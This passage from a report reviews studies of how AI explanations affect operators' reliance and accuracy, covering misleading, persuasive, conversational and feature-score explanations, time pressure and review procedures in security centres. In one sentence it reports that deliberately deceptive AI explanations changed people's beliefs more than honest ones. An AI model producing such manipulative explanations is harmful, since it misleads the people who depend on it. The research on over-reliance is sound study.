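Even when an operator accepts a right answer, a wrong explanation of it could do harm later, when the system is down and the operator has to judge a case alone. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t be Fooled*, looked for this kind of harm in 160 people learning to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart.

Participants sorted pictures into three styles. They classified six alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then a final six alone. The help came from GPT-4o, a language model, whose answers in the study were always right. One group got no help, and another saw only the answers. A third also saw correct explanations, and a fourth saw explanations that didn't fit the style GPT-4o had named. Everyone then described the three styles in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

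| Help received | Correct during the main task | Correct afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect and write that wrong explanations significantly impair people, but that is too strong for their accuracy results. In the final test, the groups with correct and wrong explanations differed by nine points, or about half a picture out of six, and the difference is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085). People who had seen wrong explanations did about as well as people who had seen no explanations, and better than people who had received no help at all. They seem to have missed the extra learning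 from a good explanation, but they still learned from twelve correct answers.

The drop from the main task to the final test also does not show that participants forgot what they had learned. The group without help dropped by almost ten points too, perhaps because participants could open notes on the three styles during the main task.

The written descriptions are more worrying, because the group with wrong explanations scored about eight points lower than the group that saw only answers, and this difference remains significant after the correction (p = 0.046). These people could still recognise the buildings, but they were worse at explaining what made a building Georgian. Similarly, the security analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues tested often classified an alert correctly without a valid reason. An operator who has learned false reasons can write them into a handover note or teach them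 to a new colleague, and an incident analyst may later accept them without checking.

Every explanation in the fourth group was wrong, which would not happen with a deployed tool, and the final test followed within minutes. A mixture of good and bad explanations might do less damage, or it might do more because people would trust them.

### Reading in what an explanation leaves out

People can also form false beliefs from accurate explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people in the United Kingdom several explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. Four in five participants had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The models were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that each explanation was faithful.

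For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation showed whether one statement was true or false, but not the other. For example, one explanation was a bar chart of how much each measurement mattered to the model overall. Participants could use it to check a claim that glucose was the most important factor, but not a claim that higher BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars did not show whether a measurement raised or lowered the risk.

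Participants correctly judged 68% of the checkable statements about the bar chart. For the uncheckable statements, the paper's regression implies a figure of about 20%, below the 33% expected from guessing at random among three answers. A plot of how the prediction changed as two measurements varied was the easiest format to read, at 85%, but participants over-interpreted it nearly as much as the bar chart. Counterfactuals were harder to read, at 53%, but participants were best at recognising the limits of this format, at 39%.

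With the bar chart, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who realised they couldn't draw one. Clear explanations may make people think they have understood more than the explanations contain. Some of the effect could come from the quiz, since people may be reluctant to answer "cannot infer" when they could choose "true" or "false". Xuan and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to use the explanations to make a decision.

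Similar mistakes are easy to make with a security alert. Suppose a counterfactual explanation shows that an alert would drop in priority if its source address were not on a threat list. This doesn't mean that the address is the main reason for the alert. An analyst who assumes it does makes the same kind of error as the one who subtracts B's SHAP score from the login model's output.

### Persuasive wording

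Language models can write a fluent argument for any prediction, so their explanations might persuade people more than a list of scores would. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) predicted that more persuasive text would make people follow the model more and decide less accurately. They recruited 320 people online, and each made 20 judgements about either whether a pupil would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount.

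All participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. A quarter of them saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked GPT-4o to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. A mildly persuasive explanation had a similar but less certain effect. The effect was weaker with the extreme version, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Having a written reason seems to have mattered more than how persuasively it was worded.

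The bird study had a similar result. Morrison and colleagues began some explanations with words such as "definitely" and others with words such as "might be", and found no effect on reliance. However, they cite an experiment by Calisto and colleagues in which an assertive or cautious tone affected how radiologists worked with a model on mammograms, so tone may matter more to some professionals.

It may seem odd that people could follow a model that is right 70% of the time more often and not become more accurate. For a yes-or-no decision,

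change in accuracy = a × (rise in acceptance of correct outputs) − (1 − a) × (rise in acceptance of wrong outputs)

where a is the model's accuracy. If a is 0.7 and acceptance rises by 10 percentage points for both kinds of output, accuracy rises by 7 − 3 = 4 points. To cancel the gain, acceptance of wrong outputs has to rise more than twice as much as acceptance of correct ones.

Marusich and colleagues found signs of this in an exploratory analysis. Participants who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as reliance on right ones. The study could also have missed a small gain in accuracy, because reliance did not rise by much.

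The same formula shows why average accuracy is a poor measure of whether persuasive explanations are safe. If a model is right 99% of the time, an explanation that makes operators accept every output will usually improve their average accuracy, but it will also remove the only check on the 1% of outputs that are wrong.

People took longest to respond after extremely persuasive explanations. Timing started only when the full text had appeared on the screen, so the measured response times exclude most of the reading time.

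All these explanations were honest attempts to support the model's own prediction. Deliberately deceptive explanations may be more persuasive. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Danry and colleagues in which such explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

### A dashboard and a chatbot with the same evidence

Conversation could make an explanation easier to accept even if nobody designed it to persuade. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people with some experience of AI to review 20 alerts from a system that detects attacks on drones. The system was right about 14 of them. One group saw only the system's verdicts. Another also had a dashboard with SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. The third could question a chatbot that drew on the same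 material.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Adopted the system's right answer after a wrong first answer | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right first answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Final decision correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations raised scores by a useful amount in this experiment, largely by leading people to accept more verdicts. Accepting all 20 verdicts would have produced a score of 70%. People who saw only the verdicts scored lower than that, so their rejections did more harm than good. The dashboard group scored four percentage points above 70%, and the chatbot group only one.

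The chatbot group was also the most likely to abandon correct answers, although it rated its explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated theirs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a coherent story discourages people from inspecting the data behind it. That is plausible, but they report statistical tests only across all three groups, not between the dashboard and chatbot groups. Each group had about 19 people, and each person saw only six wrong verdicts.

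### Feature scores and the confidence score

In the drone study, the researchers chose alerts so that the system's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. People usually want to use the confidence score. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, ran two experiments with 159 people, mostly students, and found that confidence influenced participants more than SHAP did.

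The "alerts" in the first experiment were predictions that a person in a census earned more than $50,000 a year. The 102 undergraduate participants judged ten of them, first with the person's details and the model's confidence, and then with SHAP scores as well. They were right 59% of the time before seeing the scores and 61% afterwards. A further test ruled out a difference of more than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence than merely failing to find an effect. SHAP didn't change the mental effort they reported either.

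According to their written reflections, the students relied first on the person's details and then on the confidence score. They took SHAP scores that made sense to them as a sign that the prediction was right. When the scores looked odd, they mentally raised or lowered the model's confidence. They rarely changed their minds because of the SHAP scores alone.

There was also no significant difference in the second experiment, which used a model that predicted whether pupils would pass mathematics. However, the SHAP scores did change what people noticed. For one pupil, 8 of the 27 people who saw the scores mentioned the pupil's plans for higher education, compared with 1 of the 17 who did not see them. The security analysts whom Eriksson and Grov interviewed valued SHAP and LIME for drawing attention to details in this way. But this improves a decision only if the details help people tell right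 outputs from wrong ones.

Weerts and colleagues are concerned about how much people relied on the confidence score, because a model's raw confidence often doesn't match how often it is right. That is a good reason to correct the score rather than hide it. In an earlier experiment cited by Marusich and colleagues, people made better decisions when they were shown how uncertain a model was than when they saw only its prediction.

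*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers. The analysts completed 3,735 case reviews, using cases from five data sets, one of which contained real transactions. They saw a model's score either alone or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what they substitute for a missing feature. The explanations included a bar chart and short written reasons.

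None of the eight versions made the analysts more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Standard measures of faithfulness also didn't predict which explanations analysts would find clear. Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company that had little to gain from this result. Misplaced confidence could matter even when accuracy stays the same, because an analyst who feels sure has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

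### Where explanations helped

The clearest contrary result comes from a study of mushroom picking, where accepting a wrong answer can be fatal. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of explanation in an experiment with people representative of the system's intended users. Participants saw either Grad-CAM heat maps, the most similar pictures from the training data, or visual concepts the network had learned.

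Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom experiment at a public art festival in which Leichtmann and colleagues found that explanations improved decisions. Similar pictures helped the most, and heat maps helped less than their popularity would suggest. The effects varied considerably from one mushroom to another. Explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one.

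Similar pictures probably helped because people could compare them with the mushroom in front of them and see that the gills or cap looked different, without knowing anything about the model. The same format had the strongest effects in the bird study, where mismatched pictures helped experts stand by a right answer and matching pictures persuaded them to drop it. Similar examples can therefore be powerful evidence, but they are dangerous when the model finds three convincing examples of the wrong thing.

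Census and school records offer much less to compare. Two people with the same age, education and job can have very different incomes. When a model predicts one of those incomes incorrectly, the reason may lie in something the record leaves out, and no explanation calculated from the record can reveal it. Participants may fail to catch such errors because nothing on the screen distinguishes them from correct predictions.

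The negative results from Weerts and colleagues, Marusich and colleagues, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues are weaker evidence together than they would be if the three studies had tested unrelated tasks. All three used census records to predict income, and the first two also used school records. Missing information can't fully explain the negative results, though. The earlier experiment in which uncertainty helped people used the same selection of cases as Marusich and colleagues, so at least some of the errors must have been predictable.

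The other likely difference is how much people trusted the model to begin with. In the drone study, people who saw only verdicts rejected too many of them, so a push towards acceptance helped. The same push would have harmed people who already accepted nearly everything. A centre can't know which effect to expect until it has measured how its operators behave without explanations.

These are comparisons between experiments that differed in many other ways, so they are reasonable guesses rather than established causes.

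### From volunteers to professionals

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online, and they differ from operators in ways that shift the results in different directions.

Lay participants probably follow a model more than professionals would, because they have little knowledge to check it against. In the bird study, non-experts could hardly do more than copy the model, while experts resisted wrong advice far more often. Still, three matching pictures misled many of the experts, and explanations made the analysts in the fraud study more confident but no more accurate. The fraud study fitted one statistical model to all its participants and data sets, so its main result is an average across them and doesn't describe fraud professionals alone.

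Volunteers also see only what the researchers put on the screen, while a security analyst can look up an address in the centre's inventory and a doctor can examine the patient again. A feature score that only points to an address is useless to someone who can't look it up, but it could save an analyst time. Experiments with volunteers may therefore underestimate how much explanations help professionals who can check them.

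Errors are also far more common in experiments than in most working systems. The model was wrong half the time in the bird study and 30% of the time in the drone study, whereas the alert classifier that Kalakoti and colleagues tested was wrong in 15 of 4,000 cases. Frequent errors give people good reason to stay suspicious. Marusich and colleagues also told participants after every decision whether they had been right, which few operators find out so quickly. Operators who see a wrong output once a month may accept it more readily than these volunteers did.

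The direction of these effects is therefore safer to generalize than their size. An explanation that increases reliance among volunteers will probably increase it among operators too, but not necessarily by the same number of percentage points.

Some organisations already plan for the difference between experts and novices. Some groups that use a tool for identifying animals in photographs have junior biologists work with the model first and then send their decisions to a senior colleague, who may catch a wrong match that the junior accepted. Morrison and colleagues learned this by speaking informally with the team behind the tool.

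## What time pressure does, and when to show the explanation

Studies of AI advice usually set no time limit, but an analyst with a queue of alerts has to work quickly. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research in which the stress of a deadline narrowed people's attention and left them with less working memory, so they used less of the information they had.

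The feature scores for the failed login at 10:41 are already on the screen, but the analyst has to open the centre's inventory to identify the scanner. An analyst in a hurry will probably read the scores and skip the inventory.

Under a deadline, people also give more weight to the first answer they see. Psychologists call this effect anchoring. People start from an initial answer and adjust it with some effort, but they tend to stop too early, and even earlier under time pressure. If the screen opens with "attack, 0.90", that verdict is the anchor. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with more time moved further from a model's recommendation and closer to their own knowledge.

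Finally, under a deadline, checking one alert leaves less time for the next. Looking up an address takes 20 seconds on any night, but on a quiet night the operator has that time to spare.

### Checking as a choice between effort and benefit

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people often choose to over-rely on AI after weighing the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. In many experiments, reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, so people skip it and accept the answer. If this is correct, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard but the explanation is easy to check, and people should check more when a right answer is worth more.

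The researchers tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. On small and medium mazes, people who also saw the suggested route accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw only the exit. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted wrong exits less often.

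The format of the explanation mattered as well. A route written out as "left, up, right" was no better than no explanation. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. Participants also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

These mazes were an unusually favourable test, because people can easily see a mistake in a route, as Fok and Weld point out. They can rarely do that with feature scores, so making the scores quicker to read might not help much. The studies didn't vary time pressure, but they support the idea that people check less when checking is harder, as it is under a deadline.

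Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express the choice as a formula. Let p be the model's chance of being right and q the person's chance of being right after working the case out. A right decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working the case out costs λ in time and effort. Accepting the model's answer is worth pγ − (1 − p)β on average. Working it out is worth qγ − (1 − q)β − λ. Accepting is therefore at least as good whenever

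p ≥ q − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose an analyst who investigates an alert is right 85% of the time, and the model is right 80% of the time. Investigating takes two minutes, and the difference between a right and a wrong decision is worth 50 minutes of the analyst's time. Two minutes are therefore worth 2/50, or 4 percentage points of accuracy, so the analyst should accept the model's output only if the model is at least 81% accurate. At 80%, investigating is slightly better. If a growing queue makes each minute twice as valuable, the two minutes are worth 8 points and the threshold falls to 77%. The analyst should then accept the output, even though neither the analyst's accuracy nor the model's has changed.

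That choice is sensible for the analyst but may be bad for the employer, because the analyst bears only part of the harm from a missed attack. If the employer values the right decision at 500 minutes, the threshold is about 84% even with the longer queue, and the employer would want an investigation.

An explanation can help by replacing the investigation with a quicker check, but it must have enough diagnostic value to justify the time spent reading it. If reading it takes 30 seconds and leaves the analyst as accurate as investigating would, the threshold in the busy period rises from 77% to 83%, and checking is worthwhile again. If the analyst is only 81% accurate after reading it, the threshold is only 79%, and accepting the output without checking is better.

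Holstein and colleagues also tried changing the rewards. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. Each picture came with a model's answer and its confidence, but no explanation. People who earned the same amount for every correct answer accepted the model's answer without trying the picture themselves 50.5% of the time. Another group earned less per correct answer but could get a bonus for solving pictures on which the model was unsure. That group accepted the model's answer without trying the picture 19.9% of the time.

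The targeted bonus raised accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%, and people completed fewer pictures. The paper reports the gain as highly significant, but a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation between groups of 60 people would not normally be significant. The analysis seems to have counted its statistical weights as extra participants. The fall in acceptance is far too large for such an error to explain.

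A third group could earn the bonus on every picture. They accepted even fewer answers, but some admitted choosing to "solve" pictures when they already agreed with the model, to collect the money. An employer who rewards analysts for disagreeing with a model, or for appearing to work independently, could get the same result.

### Experiments against the clock

Swaroop and colleagues tested time pressure directly with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. The AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine, and people could check that link against the rules.

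One group of participants saw this advice with the puzzle, a second saw it only after giving their own answer, a third got no advice, and a fourth got a random mixture of these three arrangements. To create time pressure, the researchers displayed a countdown for the whole session and another that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. Participants could take longer than 60 seconds.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without the timers. Among people who saw advice first, over-reliance rose from 51% to 56% under time pressure, but the change was not significant. One likely reason is that people who had worked with the timers kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so the periods without timers were not a clean comparison. That habit could matter for courses in which operators practise under time pressure.

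The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers or without.

| | Over-reliance, no timer | Over-reliance, timer | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | – | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 |
| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 |
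| Own decision first | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 |

Time pressure significantly raised over-reliance, from 41% to 59%, when people saw the advice first. The rise was smaller when they decided first. In both arrangements, time pressure lowered scores by only three points, compared with 15 points for people without advice. Advice therefore prevented some of the drop in scores, even though people checked it less under time pressure.

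The measure of over-reliance also makes the change look more harmful than it was, because it counts anyone who accepted an inferior medicine, even though that choice still earned half a point.

For a task in which all mistakes are equally serious, showing the advice first might be better. At these speeds, someone would earn roughly 22 points in 20 minutes when seeing the advice first and 17 when deciding first. But a security centre would not accept one missed attack in order to correctly close five more false alarms. The puzzle also displayed everything needed to check the advice, which an alert rarely does.

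### Experts with ten seconds

Professionals also rely more on advice when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years of experience. They first judged the images unaided, then again at least two weeks later with a model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown.

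The researchers measured reliance by dividing the distance between an expert's first and second estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance between the second estimate and the model's. For example, an expert who first said 20%, saw the model's estimate of 40% and then said 30% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

This measure counts any change as reliance, including changes that come from the ordinary inconsistency of someone judging the same image twice. But a separate analysis that accounted for the direction of the change gave a similar result. Under time pressure, the weight of the model's estimate in the final answer rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

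Rosbach and colleagues then looked for harmful changes around a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which a sample must reach for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 consultations, or 7%, an expert who had been on the right side of the threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. In another 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the right side after seeing correct advice. The 560 consultations include those in which the model was right, so when the advice was wrong, it overturned correct judgements more than 7% of the time.

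Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent. There were 19 with the countdown and 19 without. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it. With so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could be due to chance.

Overall, the model's advice still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. A hospital that withdrew the model during busy periods to prevent over-reliance might therefore cause more errors than it avoided.

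This study tested the effect of advice. The screen always showed the model's estimate together with similar examples and the cells it had detected, so the results can't show whether these explanations made experts more careful or more trusting.

### Why the results on pressure differ

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested different kinds of explanation. The researchers asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people working alone do little better than chance. Participants answered, saw a model's verdict and answered again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the verdict was right half the time. Some people saw only the verdict, some also saw words highlighted by LIME, and some saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT could have written an equally fluent explanation for the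 opposite verdict.

For some reviews, people earned their bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. With either kind of explanation, this time pressure made them less likely to switch to the model's answer when only the model was right, and less likely to keep their own answer when only they were right. It seems to have made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith instead conclude that people under time pressure relied more on the model, and one participant reported doing so, but greater reliance alone would also have led to more switches to correct answers.

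Even this conclusion is uncertain. In the researchers' statistical models, time pressure predicted lower accuracy but did not significantly predict either kind of reliance. ChatGPT's explanations improved both kinds without extra pressure, but this benefit disappeared under time pressure. When people risked losing money for wrong answers, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy changed little.

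Rosbach and colleagues cite conflicting findings on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. In time-critical scenarios, people relied on it less in work by Rieger and Manzey (2022) and more in work by Rice and colleagues (2008). Rosbach and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the task.

The order of events may explain some of it, because people who run out of time are left with whichever came first, the advice or their own answer. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, which Swaroop and colleagues describe, people decided first, and shortening the time they had to consider the advice usually reduced their reliance on it. This also fits the larger increase in over-reliance when Swaroop and colleagues showed advice first. It doesn't fully explain the hotel-review results, where people decided first but still gave up more of their correct answers under time pressure.

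### Deciding first, pausing and prompts to check

Asking operators to decide before they see the advice is the best-supported approach under time pressure. In the timed puzzles, it reduced over-reliance from 59% to 44%, but it added 14 seconds per puzzle and did not significantly improve the average score.

Deciding before seeing the advice helped some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how much they over-relied on the advice, then looked at those who had received a mixture of arrangements under time pressure. On hard puzzles, the half who over-relied more scored 55% when advice came first and 70% when they decided first. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster with advice first. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups, so the exact figures may not hold up.

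People's tendency to over-rely was fairly stable within a session, and over-reliance in the first ten minutes predicted over-reliance in the next ten. Personality questionnaires did not predict it significantly. A centre choosing the order for each analyst would therefore do better to watch how they handle cases with known answers than to give them a personality test.

Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Fogliato and colleagues suggesting that experts may pay less attention to a recommendation after putting effort into their own answer. In many security centres, analysts can only partly decide first, because they know from the alert that a model or rule has already flagged something. The centre can still hide the severity rating, the recommended action and the explanation until the analyst has recorded a first decision.

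A forced pause is simpler to add, but it provides no new evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that tested several designs meant to make people think, such as a compulsory wait before the explanation appeared. With these designs, people accepted less wrong advice but also less correct advice. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so the most popular design may be a poor choice for a centre.

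A pause is most likely to help when people are rushing more than they need to. In the hotel-review experiment, participants used about 20 of their 30 seconds on average. For an analyst who already uses the full two minutes, a compulsory pause would take time away from checking.

A prompt to check is less demanding than either, but one test in medicine was discouraging. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians in Japan three minutes for each of 20 written cases. Every case came with a patient history and ten possible diagnoses from an AI system in use at more than 1,400 medical facilities. The correct diagnosis was on the list in half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought it was on the list.

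The prompted physicians included the correct diagnosis among their answers in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13. The researchers had designed the study to detect a gain of 15 points, and the data make a benefit of that size very unlikely.

The physicians' answers to the prompt suggest why it failed. They mostly answered yes, whether or not the correct diagnosis was on the list. When it was there, they said so in 87 of 100 judgements, but when it was missing, they noticed in only 36 of 100. They made the right diagnosis more often when they had judged the list correctly, but that doesn't mean judging the list helped them, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily see whether it is there.

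The prompt asked physicians to assess the list but gave them nothing to assess it with. A prompt that names a specific check, such as "Is this address in the inventory?", might work better, but this experiment didn't test one.

### Explanations that analysts don't open

Showing explanations only on request would save time, provided operators ask for them when they need them. In a US pilot reported in 2022, they seldom did. Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues describe the pilot in *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*. They added a display of SHAP scores to the tools of a working team of 11 security analysts, to explain why a model had classified a file as malicious or benign. They recorded what analysts clicked on for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it.

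The model raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them for deeper investigation. They opened the older explanations for two of the nine alerts promoted before the change, and the new ones for two of the eight promoted after it. These numbers are far too small to compare the two displays, and they leave out the thousands of alerts that analysts did not promote. But they show no sign that a better display and a day of training led analysts to use explanations routinely.

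Nyre-Yu and colleagues think the analysts opened few explanations mainly because they had other evidence that was easier to use. The analysts could already see the model's verdict on their main screen, along with evidence such as the suspicious file itself. Working out why one of several detectors had flagged a file was rarely the quickest way to decide whether it was dangerous. The new display was also inside a folding menu in a separate program, and some analysts had missed the training. The researchers judged time pressure less important here than they had expected, so giving these analysts longer might not have led them to open more explanations.

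The people who maintained the model were more interested, because they needed to find its mistakes. All three maintainers interviewed wanted the display to show the model's confidence.

Layered detail is a compromise between showing everything and waiting for a request: the screen starts with a short summary, and the operator can open more. Rastogi and colleagues recommend this approach after surveying and interviewing security staff. Analysts they interviewed said they skipped long explanations while sorting alerts and returned for detail when they wrote reports or investigated an incident. First-line staff mostly wanted a summary and a recommended action, while senior investigators wanted to know more about the model.

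Rastogi and colleagues report that layered explanations cut the average time per alert in a simulated centre from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes, which is still well over two minutes. This is weak evidence because they don't give the number of analysts or describe how they made the comparison.

What goes in the first layer matters more than the number of layers. For the failed login, Rastogi and colleagues suggest a summary with three facts: the address has tried to log in to several machines, "admin" is not a valid user on this one, and the pattern matches a known password-guessing campaign. This is much easier to use than a list of scores. But the first two facts would also be true if the address belonged to a vulnerability scanner, so the summary could make a false alarm more convincing unless it starts with the machine's entry in the inventory.

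### A time budget for explanations

An analyst who handles 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each. Reading a 30-second explanation for every alert would take two hours, a quarter of the shift, while reading one for every fifth alert would take 24 minutes. The table compares these reading times with the 14 seconds that deciding first added to the timed puzzles and with a forced ten-second pause.

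| Measure | Extra time per alert | On all 240 alerts | On one alert in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an explanation | 30 seconds | 2 hours | 24 minutes |
| Deciding before seeing advice | 14 seconds | 56 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Forced pause | 10 seconds | 40 minutes | 8 minutes |

Using all three on every alert would take more than three and a half hours. Two minutes is only an average. If 12 of the alerts need 15 minutes each, they take three hours, which leaves 79 seconds for each of the other 228. A 30-second explanation would use more than a third of that. Breaks, handovers and bursts of alerts would further reduce the time per alert.

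The centre therefore has to choose which alerts deserve an explanation. One option is to have analysts record their own decision first and show the explanation only when the model disagrees. Suppose the analyst is right 75% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are two possible answers. They would disagree on 72 of the 240 alerts, and reading those explanations would take 36 minutes. The model would be right in 54 of the 72 and the analyst in 18, so the explanations would still have to help the analyst tell who was right each time. On another six alerts, both would be wrong, and no explanation would be shown because they agreed. There would be more of these alerts if the analyst and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

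The centre could instead select alerts by what is at stake. By the same reasoning as in the formula, an explanation is worth reading if it raises the chance of a correct decision by more than the time lost to reading it divided by the value of being right. If a correct decision is worth 50 minutes, a 30-second explanation has to raise that chance by more than one percentage point. For a routine alert worth five minutes, it has to raise it by more than ten points. Both thresholds are higher when the queue is long.

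Some explanations may not improve accuracy by even one percentage point. Neither Weerts and colleagues nor Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a significant gain from feature scores. If a centre measures no gain for a certain kind of alert, it should leave the explanation off the first screen, even when the alert is serious. The analyst can use those 30 seconds to look up the address.

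## Judging one case: the skills and a working procedure

Looking up 192.168.3.45 helps only if the analyst knows that vulnerability scanners routinely try names like "admin". Judging an explained output takes this kind of task knowledge and five other skills: knowing where the model tends to fail, reading the explanation's format, checking the explanation against the raw data, noticing missing evidence, and knowing the limits of one's own judgement. Much of the evidence about these skills comes from two studies in which people thought aloud while deciding whether to follow a model.

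### Two studies of people thinking aloud

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, recruited 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half judged whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Everyone judged 16 cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Eight of the predictions came with LIME scores, and the other eight came with the two most similar training cases, each showing the model's prediction and the true answer. The model was right on 10 of the 16 cases.

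Participants overruled the model mainly because they already felt sure of a different answer, disagreed with part of the explanation, or saw signs that the model was unreliable on that kind of case. They got about 60% right on their own. They got 61% right on incomes and 64% on professions with LIME, and 71% on both when shown similar cases. Each task had only 13 participants, so these figures are rough.

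In *Explainable recommendation*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2021) watched eight doctors and eight pharmacists from British cancer departments use a mock-up that recommended confirming or rejecting prescriptions. Each clinician judged ten prescriptions, and the explanations came in five formats. Clinicians skipped an explanation if it didn't interest them, interrupted their work, repeated what they knew, looked complicated or had little to do with their field. When they did use an explanation, some misunderstood it, looked only for support for their first guess, or thought they understood the system better than they did. Some stopped reading closely once the explanations began to look familiar, and others doubted that the explanations were valid.

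Naiseh and colleagues describe these errors but do not count them, and some may not be errors. Skipping an explanation that repeats the patient's chart saves time. One clinician wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had looked at the explanation, which is a reasonable question about a new tool.

### The six skills

People who know a task well can sometimes catch a wrong output without help from the explanation. In Chen and colleagues' study, when participants saw LIME scores for a wrong output, those who had been right on their own were right again in 13 of 31 cases, while those who had been wrong reached the right answer in only 3 of 47.

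Still, people gave up a right answer in 18 of those 31 cases. In eight of the 18, they said they had little sense of what the answer should be. In six, they found the explanation agreeable, and in four they disagreed with it but followed the model anyway.

Knowing the task includes knowing what the inputs mean. Eriksson and Grov showed security staff several features, one of which was a time-to-live value of 254. Every router that forwards a packet lowers this number by one, so 254 fits a machine one router away that sends packets with a starting value of 255. An analyst who knows this can see that the value reflects the sender's equipment and distance, and that on its own it is weak evidence of an attack.

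Knowing where the model fails was the most useful skill in Chen and colleagues' study, at least when the screen made the failures visible. Sometimes the model had misjudged both of the similar cases shown on the screen. This happened in 23 of the 78 judgements where its prediction was wrong and in none of the 130 where it was right. People answered correctly in 20 of those 23 judgements, but in only 14 of the other 55 where the model was wrong. A security centre could show the same kind of evidence if it records how past alerts turned out.

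General suspicion of AI is a poor substitute for this knowledge. One participant overruled a correct prediction because some LIME scores supported it and others opposed it, but scores can be mixed even when the model is right.

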